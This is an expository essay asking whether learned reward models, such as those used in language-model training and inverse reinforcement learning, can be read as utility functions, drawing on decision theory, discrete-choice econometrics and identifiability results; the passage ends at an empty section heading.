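# Can a Neural Reward Model Be Read as a Utility Function?

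## Learned rewards, utility functions and what it means to equate them

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that learns from human choices, ratings or demonstrations to assign a number to each option or outcome. Companies that build chatbots use reward models to teach a language model which answers people like, and transport researchers fit similar models to commuters' choices among bus, train and car. A utility function, a much older concept, represents a person's preferences by giving preferred options higher numbers. Economists have long estimated utility functions from the same sort of data about people's choices. It is therefore natural to read the network's output as a utility, and to treat the way it changes with price, delay or risk as evidence of what people want. Whether this reading is correct depends on which of the several meanings of "utility" one uses.

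Reward models can be trained on different kinds of data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, such as a driver's route through a city. The simplest kind of data, and the usual one in training language models, is a choice between two options.

### From pairwise choices to a score

An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models with human feedback, sets out the usual way to turn many such picks into a score. It rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. A neural network naturally produces numbers that may be negative, so the recipe writes each strength as the exponential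 of a score r:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that A gets 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 73% of the choices. With a gap of 2, A's predicted share is 88%. Adding 50 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

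The network is typically a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number after the model has processed the whole answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. This is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scored 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored 1 lower. This is ordinary binary classification, and Lambert calls the underlying formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

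Training on pairwise choices ignores how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. An annotator who finds A much better and one who finds it slightly better supply the same data point. Nearly everyone would take £21 over £20, so a model fitted to that choice would show an enormous gap in scores for a difference of one pound. A large gap means that people reliably choose A, but they may not care much about the difference. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to account for strength of preference by adding a term to the training loss that used graded ratings to push for wider gaps where annotators had felt strongly. According to Lambert, Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

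### Ordinal, expected and random utility

Ordinal utility, the least demanding kind, records only the order of preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that preference, and so do 1000, 2 and 1. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists whenever the person can compare every pair and the comparisons never form a cycle. The function's shape has no meaning, because any transformation that keeps the order represents the preferences equally well.

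John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got more out of preferences in the 1940s by considering lotteries, meaning options that assign a probability to each outcome. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, restates their theorem and proves it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem needs four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, ranks p at least as high as r.
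- Continuity: if q lies between a better lottery p and a worse lottery r, some mixture of p and r beats q and some other mixture loses to it.
- Independence: if p beats q, then p mixed with any third lottery still beats q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion.

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The utilities are then fixed except for the zero point and the unit, as on a temperature scale, so the gaps between them can be compared in size. Suppose a person is indifferent between a sum of cash and a gamble with a 60% chance of a holiday and a 40% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the holiday has a utility of 1, the cash has a utility of 0.6.

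Language-model training relies on this stronger kind of utility without collecting the data for it. In Lambert's account, the usual objective is the average reward over the answers the model produces, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose three answers have scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy (a mapping from situations to actions) that picks the worst or the best answer with equal probability averages 1.5, which is higher than the score from always giving the middle answer. Yet no annotator compared that gamble with the certainty of getting the middle answer. The annotators supplied only choice frequencies, and the log-odds of a choice need not match anybody's attitude to risk.

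In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert goes further, arguing that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for this kind of data. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one. This claim is sweeping, and the failures surely come in degrees. A person who occasionally violates independence may still rank short answers to simple questions fairly consistently. But Lambert's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat the score as a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

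Random utility models allow for a person who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, which ordinal and expected utility do not. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed much of the theory, traces the idea to 1927 work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), each option has a utility U = V + ε, where V is a systematic part that depends on the option's attributes and ε is a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest U.

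The random term can represent either one person whose choices vary from occasion to occasion or many people with fixed but differing tastes who each choose once. McFadden points out that these two interpretations are formally equivalent. This is awkward for a reward model that pools many annotators, because a predicted share of 73% for A fits both a hundred people who all lean mildly towards A and a group in which 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second it doesn't describe any individual's preferences.

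### The softmax layer and McFadden's logit model

The distribution of the random term fixes the formula for the choice probabilities. Suppose the terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is exp(−exp(−y)) and which McFadden's survey calls Weibull. Then the probability of choosing option k is

P(k) = exp(V(k)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(J))]

where J is the number of options. This is the logit choice rule, and with two options it is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Neural networks that sort inputs into categories commonly end in a layer, the softmax, that computes exactly this expression. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, drew the consequence for travel research. The numbers that enter the softmax layer sit where V sits in McFadden's model, so one may treat them as utilities. The hidden layers do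 the job of specifying the utility function, which in the older models an economist wrote down by hand, usually as a weighted sum of cost, time and so on. The classic logit model is then a network with no hidden layers.

The algebra is right, and the shared form permits the word "utility", but it gives no evidence of a preference behind the scores. For a fixed set of options, any list of positive choice probabilities can be written in softmax form by taking their logarithms as the scores, even if the choices come from a machine that picks at random with fixed odds. Whether the scores resemble utilities depends on how the model restricts them. In the network of Wang and colleagues, every input variable feeds into every alternative's score, so the "utility" of the train can change when the bus fare changes. Economists do not ordinarily use the word for a score that depends on the price of another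 option.

Language reward models are stricter in this respect because they score each answer to a prompt separately. If a model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each reward gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. Human comparisons don't have to follow this pattern.

The logit rule imposes another restriction, independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. (This differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.) The psychologist Duncan Luce started from this restriction in 1959 and derived the same formula. McFadden illustrates the problem with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people split evenly between the two, and the seller then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. The three options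 have equal scores, so the logit rule predicts that each gets a third of the choices and the pony's share falls from a half to a third. We would expect the pony to keep its half and the bicycles to divide the rest. The rule fails here even if everyone's preferences are stable, because tastes differ across people and the two bicycles are nearly identical.

### Complications from behavioural economics

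One person's choices can also fail to fit a single ranking. Suppose a shopper chooses the cheaper of two cameras, but switches to the more expensive one when a third, still more expensive model joins the display. No single ranking explains both choices. This is context dependence, in which the value of an option changes with the other options on offer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert also notes research on human-computer interaction in which the visual display of choices influences what people prefer. He adds that annotators' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, though the models treat the labels as independent.

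The best-known catalogue of such effects comes from prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe people as valuing gains and losses relative to a reference point, whereas the classical theory has them value their final wealth. This reference dependence allows framing effects, because a new description of the same outcome can move the reference point. People also show loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and estimated the average ratio at 1.955, so losing $10 weighs about as much as winning $20.

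Probability weighting means that people treat a rise in probability from 0 to 10% or from 90% to 100% as a bigger change than one from 30% to 40%. This is why people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, an example used by the behavioural-science blog Data Colada.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the independence axiom on 156 money managers, using bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, the managers chose between a sure $25,000 and a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68%. In the second problem, both options paid nothing if the change was below 30, and were otherwise the same as before. The independence axiom implies that this shouldn't affect the choice, because both options changed in the same way, but 77% chose the bet that could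 pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers chose the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the chance of $75,000 in the second, which is inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

Under expected utility theory, a person's caution about risk comes entirely from the curvature of the utility function. Under prospect theory, it also comes from how the person weights probabilities. If a model leaves out probability weighting, its fitted utility curve will combine both effects, which makes it harder to read preferences from the curve's shape. The same problem arises with neural networks fitted to choices between gambles.

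Researchers dispute whether these patterns are preferences at all. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) had people value certain payments that were described in parts, as lotteries are. For example, they valued 10% of $25 for sure instead of a 10% chance of $25. Probability weighting and loss aversion still appeared, often as strongly, although there were no probabilities and nothing to lose. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour consists of mistakes people make when a valuation is complicated. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the data and traced the match between the lottery and certain-payment results to the 75% of participants who had got comprehension questions wrong. Oprea replied that the remaining participants' answers clearly lean in the same direction when one looks beyond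 the median. A neural network fitted to such choices would reproduce the pattern either way, so its output would not show whether it had learned people's preferences or their mistakes.

Kahneman also questioned whether utility in the economists' sense is the kind worth knowing about. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. Jeremy Bentham had used the word in the second sense. In the paper's example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so their decision utilities are equal even though their experienced utilities differ greatly.

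People with sound memories show a milder version of this. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was less painful than what came before. The patients who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad. Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by its worst (or best) moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. They also find that people generally choose to repeat the episode they remember most favourably. A utility function fitted to such choices could therefore rank more discomfort above less.

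### Three readings of a learned reward

According to McFadden's *The new science of pleasure*, economists traditionally held that market choices provide all the measurements needed to reveal consumers' preferences and assess their well-being. On that view, a function that predicted choices well would also capture preferences and well-being. Given the evidence above, "the reward is a utility" is better split into three claims, each of which needs more support than the one before.

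On the predictive reading, the function forecasts what people will choose. Its forecasts must be accurate for choices the network did not train on, in the kind of situation where someone intends to use it. The probabilities should be right as well as the predicted winners. Among pairs with a score gap of 1, for example, people should choose the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time. This reading requires no assumptions about minds or motives. It also allows for context dependence and loss aversion, provided the network has the inputs it needs to detect them.

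On the preference reading, the function represents what people prefer. This requires that people have a reasonably stable ranking, one that does not change with the wording or the set of options offered, and that the function reproduces it, even where data are sparse. If the function pools many people's choices, someone must also specify whose ranking it represents. Inferring strength of preference or attitude to risk from the function's shape further requires either choices between lotteries or a defensible assumption about where the randomness in choices comes from. Good prediction does not show that any of these conditions hold. Wang and colleagues base their interpretation of networks on the belief, quoted from earlier work, that when prediction is consistently good "some structure must have been found". That is very likely true, but the structure could be a habit, a framing effect or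 a mistake that many people share. For mathematical reasons, several different functions may also fit even unlimited choice data.

On the welfare reading, the function measures how well off people are. This requires that people choose what is good for them, or that someone correct for the cases where they don't. A network fitted to the amnesiac's breakfast choices would predict them perfectly, but it would give the toaster that shocks the same score as the one that works, because the amnesiac is indifferent between them. The welfare reading also requires a decision about what counts as being well off, which no choice data can supply. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

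In practice, researchers can get from prediction to welfare with a single formula. Wang and colleagues compute "social welfare" as one of several quantities from a trained network. For each traveller, they add up the exponentials of the scores, take the logarithm, and divide by a factor that in standard practice converts utility into money. They then sum the results over all travellers. This formula is standard in transport economics and is correct if the scores are utilities in the full sense. It also treats one traveller's gain as exchangeable for another's at the rate set by the conversion factor. It has no term for a person whose choices contradict each other, and welfare economics has had to develop separate methods for that case.

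## How far choices determine a utility function

A learned reward can represent someone's preferences only if some utility function fits their choices, and it can do so reliably only if many different utility functions don't fit those choices equally well. Economists and computer scientists have proved much about both conditions. Most of the proofs assume unlimited data, so collecting more choices of the same kind would not close the gaps they reveal.

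### Choices that go in circles

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. Under the logit rule, a 70% share requires a score gap of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so A should score 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A. No three scores can satisfy this, because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same score, since each is preferred to one of the others and loses to the other by the same margin. The fitted model then predicts an even split for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.69 per choice, the same as guessing at random, whereas a model that stored the three percentages would get 0.61.

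The model's scores do not capture the cycle. Anyone who looked only at them would conclude that people were indifferent among the three options, although they clearly favor one option in every pair.

A cycle can also distort scores without flattening them. Suppose the log-odds favour A over B by 1 and B over C by 1, but people split evenly between A and C. A least-squares fit puts A above B by 1/3 and B above C by 1/3, so it puts A above C by 2/3. The scores understate two preferences and add a preference for A over C that is absent from the data. In general, any complete table of pairwise log-odds splits into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that no scores can produce. A researcher can compute the size of the cyclic part before relying on the scores.

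Pooling the choices of people who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle. If a third of the population ranks the options A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. But pooling cannot explain a cycle in which each majority is 70%. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority choices, so the three majorities cannot average more than 66.7% under any mixture of rankings. If the same population faces every pair, a 70% cycle therefore rules out all random utility models, including those without the logit rule.

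### Choices that nearly obey the axioms

Real choices rarely satisfy any axiom exactly, as Tversky and Kahneman's money managers showed. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that in several standard settings slight violations don't make the theory useless.

Utility in their result for lotteries is measured as in the earlier holiday example, with the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1. Under expected utility theory, an even mixture of a lottery worth 0.4 and a lottery worth 0.8 must be worth 0.6. Suppose the person's actual valuation of any mixture falls within ε of what the theory requires. Then some expected utility function differs from the person's actual utility by less than (n − 1) × ε for a lottery with n possible prizes. If ε is 0.02 and the lottery has three prizes, the two differ by less than 0.04.

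Chambers and Echenique illustrate this with a famous violation of the independence axiom. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These preferences are inconsistent with independence because the second problem only divides each chance of winning by four. Chambers and Echenique use a version of prospect theory with parameters from earlier research to calculate that raising the 25% chance to 27% would reverse the second choice, making the two choices consistent with the axiom.

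The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prizes grows. When Chambers and Echenique relax the independence axiom, their bound is ε times the square of the number of prizes. With ten prizes and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby utility function can also rank two options in the wrong order if their utilities are close. And the theorems assume that preferences are complete and transitive, so they don't apply to the 70% cycle.

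In the standard theory of delayed payments, people discount the future by a constant factor per period, so a given delay matters equally whenever it starts. If a person departs from this by at most 1% for every date and delay, some constant discount factor reproduces their valuations to within about 1% at all dates. Hyperbolic discounting, a common description of human impatience, doesn't meet this condition. It multiplies the value of a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience, and this departs further from any constant rate as the delays lengthen.

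### The soft Bellman equation

Many decisions matter mainly for what they lead to. To model them, researchers describe a person's situation as a state s, in which each action a brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). If β is the discount factor and V(s′) is the value of being in the new state, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × [sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

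In the classical theory, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, V(s) is the largest Q available in state s, and the person always takes the action that achieves it. This is a problem for anyone with data, because people in the same observed situation do different things. The remedy is to replace the maximum with a smoother function:

V(s) = σ × log[sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)/σ)]

This is the soft Bellman equation. The probability of each action follows the logit choice rule, with Q(s, a)/σ as the score. σ sets how random the behaviour is, and the model reduces to the classical theory as σ approaches zero.

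Inverse reinforcement learning and its econometric counterpart, dynamic discrete choice, both use this equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains how the two fields arrived at it separately. Rust extended McFadden's model to choices over time in the 1980s. In this approach, people always take the best action, but on each occasion the value of every action includes a random term that they know and the researcher doesn't. The term might reflect a headache that makes the gym less appealing, for example. If these terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, the expected value of the best action is exactly the smooth function above.

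Computer scientists started from the principle that a model should assume no more than the data require. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues looked for the most random decision rule that reproduces certain averages in the data, such as how much time drivers spend on motorways. A person who maximizes their ordinary reward plus σ times the entropy of their choices would follow the same rule. Entropy measures randomness and equals minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm.

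The formulas coincide because of a property of the Gumbel distribution. When a person picks an action that has probability P, its random term averages −σ log P. This average is higher for rarer actions because the random term has to be unusually favourable for the person to pick them. Averaging over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives σ times the entropy.

If two actions have the same Q and σ is 1, the situation is worth Q + log 2, or about Q + 0.69, in both theories. To an economist, the 0.69 is the benefit of being able to take whichever action suits the person better at the time. In inverse reinforcement learning, it is a bonus for unpredictability, and Rawat and Rust remark that it is not clear why anyone should care about unpredictability. Choice data cannot show which interpretation is right, because both theories predict the same probabilities. But anyone who reads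 the function as a measure of welfare has to decide whether a second, equally good option really makes a person better off by 0.69.

The approach can predict and guide behaviour at very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe an application at Google Maps in which a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This result supports the predictive reading, but it doesn't show that the rewards inside the model are the drivers' own.

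### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Choice probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between that state's Q values. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the data therefore provide 20 independent numbers, while the reward function has 30 unknowns. One number per state remains undetermined, even if the researcher knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

Potential shaping uses exactly this freedom. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

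new reward = old reward + β × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives a state's discounted potential on entering it and gives it back on leaving. The total for any complete path therefore changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same.

Suppose a person can stay at home, for a reward of 0, or go to the gym, for a reward of −2. Going to the gym makes the person fit in the next period, which gives a reward of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gym plan is worth −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. If we then assign a potential of 5 to the state in which the person has been to the gym but not yet received the reward for being fit, and 0 to every other state, the reward for going to the gym becomes −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. The reward for being fit becomes 5 − 5 = 0, so the plan is still worth 2.5.

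| Version | Going to the gym | Being fit | Staying at home | Gym plan minus home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chore | −2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pleasure | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Log-probability | −0.08 | 0 | −2.58 | 2.5 |

With σ equal to 1, all three versions predict that the person goes to the gym 92% of the time. In the chore version, the person dislikes the gym but goes in order to be fit. In the pleasure version, they like the gym and get nothing from being fit. The log-probability version uses the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward, a trick that Rawat and Rust point out. This reward always fits the choices perfectly, and it makes the value of every state zero, so the person appears never to think ahead. The choice data would not stop a flexible network from learning this reward.

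The versions come apart when the environment changes. Suppose an injury means that exercise no longer makes the person fit. If the rewards belong to the actions, the chore version now compares −2 with 0 and predicts that the person goes to the gym 12% of the time. The pleasure version still predicts 92%. No amount of data from before the injury could have shown which prediction to believe. (Some predictions about new policies do come out the same under every reward function that fits.)

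Economists usually deal with this by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. All the other rewards then follow from the choice probabilities. In the gym example, with the reward for staying at home set to 0, the gym's reward must be −2 if we assume that fitness has a reward of 5, and 2.5 if we assume that fitness has a reward of 0. Both versions fit the choices perfectly, so researchers can't detect a wrong assumption from the data. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous".

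### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out, for several kinds of data, which changes to the reward function could not be detected even with an unlimited amount of that data. In their set-up, a reward can also depend on the state an action happens to lead to. Potential shaping is then harmless in a new environment, because the adjustment depends on the state the person actually reaches.

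But this set-up brings another ambiguity, which could be called redistribution across outcomes. Suppose a gym visit leaves the person fit half the time and injured half the time. Rewards of +10 for getting fit and −10 for getting injured average zero, as do rewards of 0 and 0. The person decides using only the average, so an observer can't tell these cases apart by watching whether they go to the gym. If a better trainer raises the chance of getting fit to 80%, the first average rises to 6 and the second stays at 0.

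The table gives their main results. It leaves out rewards for events that can never happen, because no data can determine those rewards. A history is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any part of one.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Action probabilities under a softmax rule | Potential shaping; redistribution across outcomes |
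| Logit choices between complete histories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Logit choices between fragments of any length | None |
| Error-free choices between fragments | A change of scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the order and keeps zero at zero |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete histories | A change of scale; potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |

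Comparisons of fragments do so well because they allow direct questions. In the gym example, a researcher can ask the person to choose between a gym visit, considered in isolation, and nothing. The person picks the visit 12% of the time in the chore version and 92% of the time in the pleasure version, so this question distinguishes the two versions, which years of watching the person's behaviour could not do.

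Choices with errors reveal more than choices without them, because error-free choices show only which option is better, whereas the frequency of errors shows how close the decision was. This works only if errors follow the logit rule, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". The choice of £21 over £20 breaks the rule, which predicts more mistakes when less is at stake, because people make few mistakes when a comparison is easy.

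How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Engineers who want a machine to act well in the environment where they collected the data can mostly ignore it, because the reward functions that fit the data usually lead to the same behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes involve chance. Engineers also can't rely on this agreement in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if redistributing reward across outcomes leaves the data unchanged, the average learned reward for an action can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. For someone who wants to know whether people like going to the gym, the ambiguity is a problem even in the original environment. With finite data, networks retrained on the same choices can also disagree.

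### Separating preferences from mistakes

These results assume that the researcher knows how people turn their preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a "planner", which converts any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer must infer both from the person's behaviour. Even if the observer knows that behaviour perfectly, every reward function fits it without further assumptions, because the planner might ignore the reward function. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose.

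Scientists who face many explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, and this takes very little extra code. So no combination that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
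2. A short program can also turn the behaviour into some absurd combinations. For example, the reward is zero for everything and the planner just lists what the person does. Or the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. These combinations are therefore about as simple as any that fit.
3. Take a sensible combination, multiply the reward function by −1, and have the planner do what it would previously have done for the opposite reward. The behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly, but the person now appears to hate everything they love.
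4. A sensible combination is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain many details about human biases that the behaviour alone doesn't settle.

The fourth step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to specify the size of every such effect. They also cite evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that the same person's judgements can depend on the order of the questions. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible combination has a very short description, so they have to restrict themselves to languages that seem reasonable.

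But the third step holds even without the conjecture, and it is already a serious problem. If we can't use simplicity to tell whether people want something or want to avoid it, we can hardly use it to settle finer questions. Observing people in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the reversed combination can reproduce their behaviour in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable, because people constantly judge what others want and their judgements often agree. They infer that humans share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Anyone who reads preferences from a reward model also makes such assumptions, usually by adopting the logit rule. Under that rule people choose better options more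 often than worse ones, which excludes the reversed combination. The remaining question is whether the rule is close enough to the truth.

### Adding assumptions and data

A wrong assumption about how a person errs can make an estimate of their reward function worse than having no data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known reward functions and known biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. They produced each bias by altering one part of the Bellman equation, then used statistical inference to recover the reward function from the behaviour. When they assumed that a biased person made only random errors, their estimate of the reward function could be worse than their initial guess.

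Biased behaviour was often more informative about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the bias was modelled correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so watching them provided almost no information about which function was correct (0.004 nats out of a possible 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them provided 0.70 nats. In simpler simulated environments, every bias except the one modelled on prospect theory was, at some strength, more informative than full rationality. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its exact strength.

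This is encouraging, but it doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because the simulation supplies knowledge about biases that they argue can't be learned from behaviour. Researchers need another way to learn about biases, and one possibility is to study tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Oprea's experiment with guaranteed payments is an example, since a guaranteed 10% of $25 is worth $2.50 to anyone.

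Observing people in several environments reduces the ambiguity from potential shaping. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that choices in two environments determine the reward function up to a constant if the transition probabilities differ enough. In the gym example, a researcher could wait for the injury and see whether the person stops going. The method works only if the person's tastes and choice rule stay the same and the researcher knows what the person believes. Someone who wrongly thinks that exercise still works will keep going to the gym, and a researcher who doesn't know this will conclude that they enjoy it.

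Most methods assume that people's beliefs are accurate, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Occasionally researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who could safely assume that servers want to win the game. This let them infer what the servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions.

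In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) separate what a person wants from how much risk they will accept to get it. In their model, the person maximises the expected value of U(total reward), and the curvature of U represents their attitude to risk. In their example, a person choosing between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing may well gamble if they have already won €1,000, but may prefer the €50 if they have won nothing. Standard models of inverse reinforcement learning do not capture this difference, because in them a choice depends only on the current state and not on earlier winnings.

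Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as given, which is reasonable when it is money, and infer U. They prove that U has no effect on the best behaviour when the outcome of every action is certain, so U can't be inferred from choices without risk. Even choices with risk are usually consistent with a range of curves for U, and these curves can predict different behaviour in a new environment. Choices from several environments narrow the range. Learning the reward and U together is harder, and they leave it for later work.

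### Regret and summed reward

Comparisons of fragments came out best in the work of Skalse and colleagues, on the assumption that people judge a fragment by adding up the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a paper last revised in 2023, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount of value that a fragment loses compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, it is

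regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from then on. The probability of preferring one fragment to another follows the logit rule, with minus the regret as the score.

Suppose each step in a task gives a reward of −1 until the player reaches a goal five steps away. One player takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both fragments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first player ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second ends seven steps from it and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first fragment, which seems much more plausible.

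Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary moves cost a little. They then compared pairs of short drives. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. On comparisons that the models had not trained on, the average penalty was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Regret described these choices better, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

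A driving experiment gives more direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a fragment. Among pairs of drives with the same difference in summed reward, participants tended to prefer the drive that ended in a better position relative to its start. However, the experiment had taught them the rewards, and the task had a clear goal. People comparing two essays or two holidays may have no notion of the best possible behaviour.

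Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of fragments determine which decision rules are best if people judge by regret, but sometimes fail to if people judge by summed reward. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. Someone who always prefers the fragment with the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. They would give the same ranking if the reward for winning were 9, although the risky action would then be worse on average than the safe one. Summed-reward comparisons of equally long fragments also stay the same if one adds a constant to the reward for every step. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes that reward +1, and the best plan is then to avoid the goal for ever.

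Preferences are even harder to read from people's choices if they judge by regret. The gym visit and being fit both have zero regret in the chore and pleasure versions, and staying at home has a regret of 2.5 in each. These people will therefore answer every comparison the same way whichever version is true, even if the researcher asks about a single step. A network trained on their answers under the usual assumption of summed reward could fit them perfectly with a reward of 0 for the gym, 0 for being fit and −2.5 for staying at home.

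## What feature attribution, partial dependence and counterfactual queries measure

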